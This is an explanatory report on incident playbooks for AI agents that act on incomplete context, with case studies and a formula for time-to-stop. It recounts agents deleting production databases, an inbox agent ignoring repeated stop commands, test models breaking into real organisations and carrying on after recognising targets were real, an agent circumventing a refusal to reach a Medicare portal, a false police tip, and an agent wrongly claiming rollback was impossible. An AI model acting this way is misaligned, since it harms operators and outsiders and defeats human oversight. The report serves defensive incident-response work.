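# Incident playbooks for AI agents that act on incomplete context: detection, containment and the time available

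## What it means for an agent to act on incomplete context

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools that change other systems. It may edit files, query databases, send messages or place orders, often with the same access rights as the staff whose work it takes over. An agent can do damage without any attacker if it misreads an instruction, loses one along the way, or lacks a fact about the system it is changing. An incident playbook is a security team's written procedure for when something goes wrong, and it sets out who acts, in what order and with what authority. Teams have mostly written their playbooks with a hostile person in mind. An agent that errs on its own needs a different playbook, partly because of how it gets its information.

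### How an agent works and where facts drop out

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs separate software, called the harness, to open files and run commands. The harness assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. A tool call is a request to an outside program, such as a database query or a file deletion.

A hypothetical agent has the task of freeing disk space on a company's servers. The harness first assembles the input, which consists of standing instructions from the operator (the company or person that runs the agent), a description of each tool, and the request itself. The model outputs a tool call to list the storage volumes, and the harness runs the call and adds the list to the input. The model then makes a call to find out when each volume was last used, and the harness adds the dates. Next, the model makes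 a call to delete a volume, and the harness carries it out. This loop continues until the model produces a closing message instead of another call. The full sequence of inputs, tool calls and results in one run is called the trajectory.

An agent's context consists of the instructions, history, retrieved documents and tool results that the model has when it chooses an action. Its only other knowledge is general knowledge from training, which does not include the current state of a company's servers. An employee about to delete a volume might remember a colleague saying that finance is moving its archive there. The agent would know this only if someone had written it down and the harness had fetched it.

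A needed fact can go missing at several points in the loop. It may never enter the context, because nobody recorded it or because a document search returned five results and the right one ranked sixth. The harness may also drop part of a tool's output before passing it on. A fact can also be correct when it enters the context and then go out of date. For example, the list of volumes was right at nine o'clock, but at half past nine a colleague began to use one of them.

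An agent can also lose context because a model can take in only so much text at once, and a long run produces more than fits. Some harnesses truncate the conversation, dropping the oldest text, including instructions from the start. Others use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary, usually written by a model. A summary tends to keep the state of the work but can easily leave out a prohibition that has not been relevant so far. Finally, the model may overlook or misread a fact that is in its context.

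None of these gaps is marked in the context. After compaction, the context still looks orderly and complete, and the model chooses its next action as it would with full context. The agent may well have a tool that could look up the missing fact, but nothing in the input prompts it to do so.

### Four kinds of context failure

In this report, a context failure is harm or near-harm caused by a missing, lost, false or misread piece of context, with no attacker involved.

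A *lost instruction* is one that the operator gave and the harness later dropped, by truncation or compaction. For example, a shop owner asks an agent to revise a price list but not to publish it. Two hundred tool calls later, the summary of the run includes only the request to revise it, and the agent publishes the list.

When an agent has a *missing or stale fact about the system*, its instruction is complete but its picture of the system is wrong. For example, an agent told to delete unused storage volumes may work from a three-week-old inventory that lists a volume as unused, even though the payroll department began using it on Monday.

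An agent has a *false belief about the environment* when it is wrong about where it is working, for instance when it treats a live system as a test. "False belief" is shorthand for a mismatch in which the context describes one environment and the tool calls reach another. For example, an agent sends four hundred trial payments to a server that its notes describe as a test server, but the configuration file holds live credentials, so four hundred customers are charged.

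An agent can have the full text of an *ambiguous instruction* and still read it the wrong way. For example, a manager writes "clear out the old accounts" and means the ones that customers closed years ago. The agent deletes the accounts with the earliest opening dates, which belong to the firm's most loyal customers.

This division is the reference's own, and a single incident can involve several kinds. For example, compaction might drop a note that a server is live, leading the agent to treat the server as a test copy and therefore interpret a vague request to "reset everything" as broadly as possible. The distinction matters in practice because changing how the harness summarises would help the shop owner but not the payroll department.

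### Incident response without an intruder

Incident response is the organised work of finding, stopping and repairing a security failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to it, SP 800-61. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) dates the guide to 2004, with revisions in 2012 and 2025.

The older editions described a cycle of four phases. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, listed them in an abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Containment stops further harm before anyone knows the cause or has repaired the damage. Eradication removes whatever the attacker left behind, such as malicious programs or stolen accounts. Lessons from the final phase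 inform the next round of preparation. Saul considered the cycle proven but thought that each phase "requires rethinking" when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent, though this wording still assumes that there is an attack.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), Revision 3 of SP 800-61, replaces the four-phase cycle with six functions because the pace of incidents has changed. At the time of the 2012 edition, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and teams usually finished response and recovery within a day or two. Now incidents are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Govern, Identify and Protect continue whether or not an incident has occurred. In Detect, Respond and Recover, the team finds and analyses a possible compromise, acts on it, and restores the affected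 systems. The team applies lessons from an incident to the first three functions as soon as it learns them.

An agent's honest mistake can count as an incident under the guide by Nelson and colleagues, provided that the agent broke one of the organisation's policies. The guide takes its definition of an incident from US federal law. The first part covers an occurrence that jeopardizes, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system. An agent that deletes data through an account its operator issued arguably has that authority. The second part covers a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies, and it requires no attacker. However, all seven of the guide's examples, from ransomware to phishing, begin with an attacker.

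When an incident has no intruder, several things that responders rely on stop working, starting with detection. Security tools look for signs of someone who should not be there, such as a login from an odd place, a stolen password or an unknown program, but an agent that errs uses its own valid credentials. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May workshop raised this difficulty, saying that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture unauthorized agent actions.

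Permissions are little help either, because they attach to an account and a tool, while the limits of a task usually exist only in a sentence of the instructions or in the operator's head. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. If its account can place orders, the ordering system will accept one. Each call is permitted, and the harm comes from going outside the task scope, meaning the systems, data and actions that the operator meant the agent to use for this task.

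When an agent acts on incomplete context, there is no intruder to remove, so the usual response to a break-in doesn't fix the problem. If a team stops the agent, gives it new credentials and restarts it with the same three-week-old inventory, the cause remains. Stopping the agent can also be difficult. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop participants pointed out that an agent reaches many tools and connected services, so isolating one machine may not end its activity.

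Much of existing incident response still applies. Restoring a database from a backup works the same way whether a person or an agent deleted it, and narrow access rights limit what an agent acting on incomplete context can do, just as they limit an attacker. NIST is more pessimistic about the framework as a whole. In its workshop report, described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it warns that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when teams apply them to AI. The agency is considering a second part of SP 800-61 to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, but its road map sets no deadlines.

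Estimates of how common incidents without an intruder will be are largely guesswork. In June 2026 Craig Porter, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, forecast that at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions will come from internal violations of company policy rather than malicious attacks. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports the figure without a target year or method, so it should be treated only as a consultancy's forecast. Porter's internal violations include the oversharing of information and unacceptable use as well as "misguided AI behavior", so an employee who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot may count alongside an agent that wipes a disk. Agents' own mistakes could therefore make up a large or small share of that 80%.

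### Telling a mistake from prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text where an agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. On the surface, it closely resembles a context failure, because in both cases the credentials are valid, the calls are permitted and the same files are lost.

Prompt injection and context failure differ in the origin of the text that led to the action. Suppose an agent sends a customer list to an outside address. If it did so because a supplier's email contained a hidden line telling it to, this is prompt injection. If the operator asked it to share the list with "our partner" and it took last year's partner from an old address book, this is a context failure. In the first case, an adversary now has the list, may try again, and may have sent the same email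 to other agents. The second case involves no adversary, but every agent that uses the old address book is at risk. A log of tool calls alone will show the same transfer in both cases, so responders also need the context the model had when it acted and a record of who wrote each part of it.

Official categories make a similar distinction. At the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories for NIST's work. The AI system is the object of an attack in the first, which includes prompt injection, and the subject in the second, where the harm comes from misuse or malfunction. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, similarly separates intentional failures, such as poisoned training data, from unintentional ones, such as unauthorized decisions and user error. A context failure is a malfunction in NIST's scheme,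 which puts it in the same category as deliberate criminal misuse.

### The US definition of a control incident

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. The guidance uses "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", following a September 29 executive order that told federal agencies to make this substitution in official documents. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so "SI agent" does not imply superhuman intelligence.

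The practices introduce the term "SI control incident" (here, control incident). According to the National Law Review, this is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" the operator imposed to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident, although one was about to happen or could reasonably have been foreseen. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The harm can extend beyond computers, and the agencies' examples include unauthorized payments, messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

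"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. The definition therefore excludes actions an agent takes under prompt injection, because an adversary directed them. It excludes the actions of a deliberately backdoored model for the same reason.

It is less obvious whether the definition covers an honest misreading. The definition does not depend on motive, so a mistake can meet it without any deceit. The criteria are whether the operator directed the act and whether the act breached a limit, and the four invented cases differ on these two points.

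| Kind of context failure | Did the operator direct the act? | Did the act breach a limit? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction (price list) | No, the owner had forbidden it | Yes, an explicit one | Yes, if significant |
| Missing or stale fact (payroll volume) | Broadly yes: deleting volumes was the task | No stated one | Probably not |
| False belief about the environment (live payments) | Only for a test system | Yes, an implicit one | Probably |
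| Ambiguous instruction (old accounts) | By the words yes, by the meaning no | Only if the unstated meaning sets the scope | Open, leaning yes |

These answers are an interpretation of the wording, not a ruling by the agencies. For the ambiguous instruction, the phrase "intended task scope" favours the manager's meaning over the agent's reading. The National Law Review describes the question as whether the agent "departed from its mandate", which leaves room to argue about what the mandate was. The payroll case could also go the other way, on the view that every company has an implicit policy against destroying data in use and the deletion breached it. But that reasoning would make almost any serious error a control incident, so a term meant for agents that overstep their controls would also cover agents that are simply wrong.

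In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga calls the definition's exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot, because the affected organisation experiences an intrusion whatever caused the agent's behaviour. The article also gives a real example of false information about the environment: models being tested at the AI developer Anthropic had information that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection. The objection is only partly fair as a criticism of the agencies' categories, because sorting incidents by cause is useful once the cause is known. But it is a strong argument against requiring responders to categorise an incident before they act. In the first minutes, nobody knows whether the agent sent out the customer list because of instructions hidden in an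 email or because its address book was out of date, and it needs to be stopped in either case.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA describes the practices as aimed at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment" systems with reduced safeguards. They may also apply to companies that only deploy such agents. A firm whose purchasing agent orders ten thousand chairs can adopt the same terms, but if it uses its playbook only for control incidents, it may not turn to it when payroll data disappears.

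## Recorded incidents and how long each took to stop

Only a few agent incidents are documented in enough detail to establish a timeline. In companies and on private computers, the damage was usually a deletion, which the owner noticed quickly because something was missing. At AI laboratories, agents under test acted on other people's systems, and months could pass before anyone noticed. The useful details are how long the harmful action ran, how soon someone noticed it, what stopped it and how much was recovered, but few accounts include all four.

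### PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and fleets. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes.

The fullest account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent found a mismatch in its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It used an access token (a password for programs) from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also permitted deletions.

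The agent lacked one fact, that the volume held live customer data. When Crane later asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. In nine seconds, a single tool call deleted the database and the backups stored on the same volume. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation, so nobody had a chance to intervene. Within ten minutes, Crane had appealed publicly to Railway's chief executive.

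Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the deletion but not on the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups, and that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. Both men may be accurately describing what they could see. Crane also writes that every Railway token has full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds but concedes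 that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required.

Reports also differ on the date. Crane's text puts the deletion on Friday, April 24, as does Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

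The best evidence for the recovery time is a message from Crane, reproduced by Tom's Hardware, announcing that Railway had recovered the data. It is dated April 27, about three days after the deletion. The "30-hour outage" in some retellings seems to be a misreading. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already working again, with gaps, on the old backup. ChatAI states both that restoring the business took 30 hours and that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion. How long the service was completely down remains unreported.

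Another Railway customer, who had lost a volume around April 13, asked in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* for any snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway extended the window to API deletions after the PocketOS case.

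### DataTalks.Club

The incident at DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online, took about an hour to develop, and the owner, Alexey Grigorev, had several chances to stop it. On the evening of February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, which creates and removes cloud systems according to a written description. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file, and if that file is missing, it proceeds as if nothing exists yet.

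Grigorev had put the new site into the same Terraform setup as his course platform to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

A missing state file contributed indirectly to the deletion of the database. Grigorev's post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes the sequence. At about 10 p.m. he began without the state file, which was still on his old computer, and Terraform started to build everything from scratch. He noticed the long list of new resources, asked the agent about it and cancelled the run. Terraform had already created some duplicates, so he told the agent to identify and delete only those. Meanwhile he fetched the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

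Grigorev did not notice the swap. The agent then said it would use Terraform's destroy command, since Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This sounded logical to him, and he let it run. The command deleted the live platform, including the database, network and load balancers, along with the automatic snapshots.

Fortune (2026), in a shorter retelling, attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. This explains how the trouble started but omits the swap, which matters for prevention. A check for a missing state file would have caught the duplicates but allowed the destroy command, because by then the wrong state file was present.

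Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission requests. A request might not have stopped the command, because Grigorev read the agent's announcement before it ran and saw nothing wrong. He too thought the command would affect only the duplicates.

Grigorev discovered the loss when he opened the course platform and found it down. In his timeline, he puts the deletion at about 11 p.m. but does not say how long the command ran. Around midnight he paid for faster AWS support, and about half an hour later the support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console. The platform was back at about 10 p.m. the next day. He gives the recovery time as 24 hours, although the times he lists put it closer to 23. One table in the restored database held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. As at PocketOS,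 the data was recovered from a copy that only the hosting company could reach.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, caught her agent while it was still deleting emails. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini in her home, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. Fortune (2026) reported on February 23 that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

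Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. According to Yue, whom Willison (2026) quotes, the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

A screenshot that Willison describes shows that Yue then asked the agent from her phone, at 6:00 p.m., what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. Yue then ran to the computer and stopped the agent there, but she did not report when.

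Compaction can explain why the agent began deleting, but not why her messages had no effect, since she sent them afterwards. The harness may have held them until the current run finished, but none of the accounts establishes this.

It is also unclear how much mail she lost. Fortune writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, whereas the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. At least one command in the screenshot was meant to move mail to the trash, where mail services usually keep it for some time. She may therefore have been able to recover much of it, but no figure for the recovery exists.

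### The Antigravity drive deletion

There is less evidence about the case involving Google's programming tool Antigravity. The *Antigravity IDE* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates it to November 27, 2025. A user known as Tassos M reported that the agent had deleted his entire D: drive when it tried to clear a project's cache (its temporary files). He said recovery had largely failed. Google said it was investigating.

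A press report in the same AI Incident Database quotes the agent telling the user that the clean-up command "appears to have incorrectly targeted" the whole drive instead of the project folder. If that is right, the agent understood the request but got the location wrong. It may have lacked information about where the folder was, or it may have composed the command badly, which would not be a context failure. The user had switched on a mode that lets the agent execute commands without his input, and he accepted part of the responsibility. There is no record of how long the deletion took or how long it was before he noticed.

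### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve hidden information. Because the model is told to attack, the exercise is safe only if the network is isolated from outside systems.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines, which belonged to Anthropic's evaluation partner Irregular, were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six.

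Four of the six runs affected the same company. Irregular had invented a target whose name happened to match a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target, it found the real company instead. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, also connected to the internet by mistake in a test with Irregular, broke into a real site that shared a fictional company's name.

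In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package before Anthropic or Irregular knew that anything had gone wrong.

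In the remaining case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Later in the run, it recognised that the machine was unrelated to the exercise and stopped on its own.

The earliest of these incidents dates to April. Anthropic only began looking for them on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, had identified all three incidents by July 24, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27. It could initially reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Members of the US Congress objected in a letter published by Representative Casar's office that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three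 months.

The first review also missed a separate batch of transcripts, one of which recorded a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found this case only in August, after a search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review.

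Anthropic described the July cases as closer to a harness and operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It argued that the models did what the exercise asked but had false information about where they were. This is a fair account of how each run began, but it is less convincing for what came later, because evidence that the targets were real did not reliably stop the models.

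In all four runs against the company with the matching name, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that a system was real, and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. Only the internal research model stopped. Anthropic sees a hint that newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The cases suggest that giving a model a missing fact partway through a run may come too late if it has already settled on an interpretation that explains the fact away.

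### The police tip and the Medicare portal

A model that hasn't been given a hacking task can also affect outsiders without anyone noticing. On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

The model was in an automated test in which it made up and carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions". They were probably meant to prevent damage to websites, which a false witness statement doesn't cause, so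 the case is closest to an ambiguous instruction.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports, citing the police statement, that on September 28, 72 days after the event, Anthropic discovered the submission and ended the automated test that had produced it. The company told the police on October 7, day 81, and the department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the incident's real-world impact minimal. The impact was minimal in good part because a spam filter caught the message, and the police have not explained why it did.

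In Australia, the delay was similar but the intrusion was more serious. An OpenAI agent was assigned to research public spending on medicine in an internal test without the safeguards of the public models. According to the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records.

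OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, 54 days later, during a review of billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, on September 10. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email.

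TechRadar reports a delay of 84 days before notification. Counting from the Australian date gives 83 days, and the difference is probably because it was still June 18 in the United States.

The Medicare case may not be a context failure. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes deputy prime minister Richard Marles as saying that the agent hacked the portal after being refused certain information. The refusal was in the agent's context, and the agent found a way around it. OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend" does not identify any fact that the agent lacked. The case is included for its timing, because a laboratory that takes weeks to find a deliberate circumvention in its records would probably take at least as long to find an honest mistake.

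In both cases, nothing broke at the laboratory and the tests appeared to run normally. Other organisations were affected, and they had no reason to be looking for an AI agent.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

Nearly all of these accounts come from people with a stake in them. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his account, which he wrote while the recovery was still in doubt. Railway's reply also advertises its own tools. Anthropic investigated itself, although it said that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, would carry out a review with access to all the transcripts. Grigorev's post-mortem is perhaps the most trustworthy of the company cases because he blames himself and gives clock times, but it is still one person's recollection.

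The selection is also skewed toward dramatic incidents. A deleted company database is more likely to be reported than a wrongly archived folder, and near-misses hardly appear at all. If agents often begin something harmful and a person or a permission setting stops them in time, these cases make agents look harder to stop than they are. Undetected incidents bias the record in the opposite direction. The laboratory cases came to light only because companies searched old transcripts, and most businesses that run agents have probably never done such a search.

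Nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents, because the number of comparable agent runs is unknown. Only Anthropic's first review gives a denominator, counting six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure covers only cyber evaluations in which the model could have reached the internet, and it leaves out the January case that the review missed. It can't be used to estimate the rate for a coding agent with access to a company's live database.

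Incident counts are also uncertain. The TechRadar article puts the number of cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026 at roughly 30, but by its author's own tally the true figure is more likely over 80. About half of the cases reached an outside party. The count depends heavily on what the person counting treats as a separate incident. Anthropic's six runs, for example, could be three incidents or six.

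Several explanations of why an agent acted come from the agent itself, written after the event in answer to an angry question. The PocketOS agent's reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is newly generated text and may be a plausible story about the deletion rather than a record of what led to it. An earlier case shows that such statements can be wrong. In July 2025 an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software companies, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the database back, but he tried anyway and the rollback worked.

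### The times side by side

Users harmed by their own agents generally noticed within the hour, and Yue noticed while the deletion was still running. The laboratories found harm to outsiders by searching old records, between about two and seven months later. Two people interrupted an agent partway through. Yue stopped hers at the computer, and Grigorev cancelled the first Terraform run an hour before he let the second one finish. No automatic monitor on the operator's side is reported to have stopped an agent. The two automatic controls that limited the damage, PyPI's removal of the package and the police spam filter, belonged to the receiving organisations.

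| Case | How long the harmful action ran | Time until someone noticed | What ended or limited it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | Within 10 minutes | Nothing; the call finished | About 3 days for the full data; a 3-month-old backup in the meantime |
| DataTalks.Club | Not reported | Within about an hour | Nothing; the command finished | About 24 hours |
| Yue's inbox | At least 3 minutes; end not reported | During the deletion | Yue, at the computer | Not reported |
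| Antigravity drive | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Largely failed |
| Anthropic: company with the matching name | Not reported | Up to about 3 months | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic: PyPI package | About 1 hour online | Up to about 3 months | PyPI's automatic removal | Not reported |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Not reported | Up to about 3 months | The model stopped | Not reported |
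| Anthropic: January case | Not reported | About 7 months | Not reported | Not reported |
| Philadelphia police tip | A single form; time not reported | 72 days (police: 81 days) | Police spam filter | None needed; the tip never reached investigators |
| Medicare portal | Not reported | At most 54 days (agency: 84 days) | Not reported | Not reported |

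## How much time there is to stop an agent

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, while Summer Yue's agent deleted mail for at least three minutes. Whether a team can stop the agent in time depends on how fast it does harm and how fast people respond.

### A formula for the harm

The following formula, which is this reference's own, relates the two speeds:

**Total harm = h × (r × (d + a + s) + q)**

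- *h* is the harm from one action.
- *r* is the number of harmful actions per second.
- *d* is the delay until someone or something detects the problem.
- *a* is the delay until someone decides to stop the agent.
- *s* is the delay until the stop takes effect.
- *q* is the number of actions already queued, which go ahead despite the stop.

Suppose a mail agent meant to archive newsletters starts deleting every message, at two per second. An alert reaches the engineer on duty after 60 seconds. She spends 120 seconds reading the log and deciding to act, then revokes the agent's access, which takes another 30 seconds to take effect. By then the agent has run for 210 seconds and deleted 420 messages. If it has also queued 50 deletions that the mail service still carries out, the loss rises to 470. With *h*, the harm per deletion, set at one message, the total harm is 470 messages. If she can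 restore nine in ten from the trash, *h* falls to 0.1 and the total harm to 47.

Suppose an automatic stop triggers after 20 deletions, which the agent reaches in 10 seconds. If the harness refuses the twenty-first deletion, the loss is 20 messages. If the counter only starts the same 30-second revocation, the agent deletes another 60 messages before the revocation takes effect.

| Arrangement | d + a + s, in seconds | Messages lost, without the queue |
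|---|---|---|
| People detect, decide and revoke | 60 + 120 + 30 | 420 |
| Detection takes half as long | 30 + 120 + 30 | 360 |
| The engineer needs no time to decide | 60 + 0 + 30 | 180 |
| A counter triggers revocation after 20 deletions | 10 + 0 + 30 | 80 |
| The harness refuses the twenty-first deletion | 10 + 0 + 0 | 20 |

In this example, deciding in advance when to stop the agent saves four times as many messages as halving the detection time. Other cases have a different bottleneck. Yue's agent kept going after she told it to stop, so a working stop command would have helped her more than a faster alert.

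A fixed limit also interrupts legitimate work. An agent that is supposed to clear out 5,000 old messages would stop after 20, and someone would have to let it continue. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the agent acts at a steady rate and that each action does equal harm. If an agent leaks customer records, leaking the first hundred may cause most of the harm.

### How fast organisations think they are

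Participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk. Surveys from 2026 suggest that many organisations would need hours to respond, but these surveys are based on what security staff believe, and none of them timed a response.

IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten were confident they could find rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could assess the impact within minutes. These figures reflect opinions rather than measured performance, and WanAware benefits commercially from a gap between finding an agent and knowing what it did.

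In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, 26% said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% could not identify or stop one at all. Okta sells software for managing access, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. A survey by the security vendor Cequence asked about detection and containment together. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 32.2% could do both within minutes by automatic means, and nearly 55% needed hours and manual steps. Another 8% would find the problem at a scheduled review and 4% only after measurable impact. The sample was small, apparently about 200 organisations, since Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* equates 3.5% of respondents with seven organisations.

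In a poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident (*Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, 2026). Only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation tested regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. This is a reason to doubt the "within minutes" answers in the other surveys, because people who have never rehearsed a shutdown are guessing how long it takes.

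Even an accurate answer of "within an hour" would not help much against a fast agent, because an agent that deletes two messages a second would delete 7,200 in that time.

### When one call does all the harm

The formula stops being useful when a single call does all the damage, because total harm is then *h* however short the delays are. The PocketOS agent deleted Jer Crane's database with one request. An alert at the moment of the call would have told him sooner, but it would not have saved the database.

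Three controls can still help. A narrower permission prevents the agent's account from making the call. A pre-action check holds the call until a rule, another model or a person allows it. A hold period lets the call through but delays its final effect so someone can cancel or reverse it.

It is therefore useful to sort an agent's possible actions before deciding how to control them.

| Class of action | Example | Is a stop during the run useful? | Controls that can work |
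|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated and reversible | Moving 5,000 files to the wrong folders | Yes; a late stop means more tidying up | Monitor, stop, undo |
| Repeated and irreversible | Sending wrong invoices to customers one at a time | Partly; what has gone out stays out | Limit on number or rate, automatic stop, hold period |
| Single and irreversible | Deleting a storage volume along with its backups | No | Narrower permission, pre-action check, hold period |

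A single reversible action needs only a working undo. Whether an undo is enough depends on the system as much as on the action. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible from the dashboard but permanent through the API. It also depends on everything the call sets off. Alexey Grigorev's agent removed a whole platform with one Terraform command.

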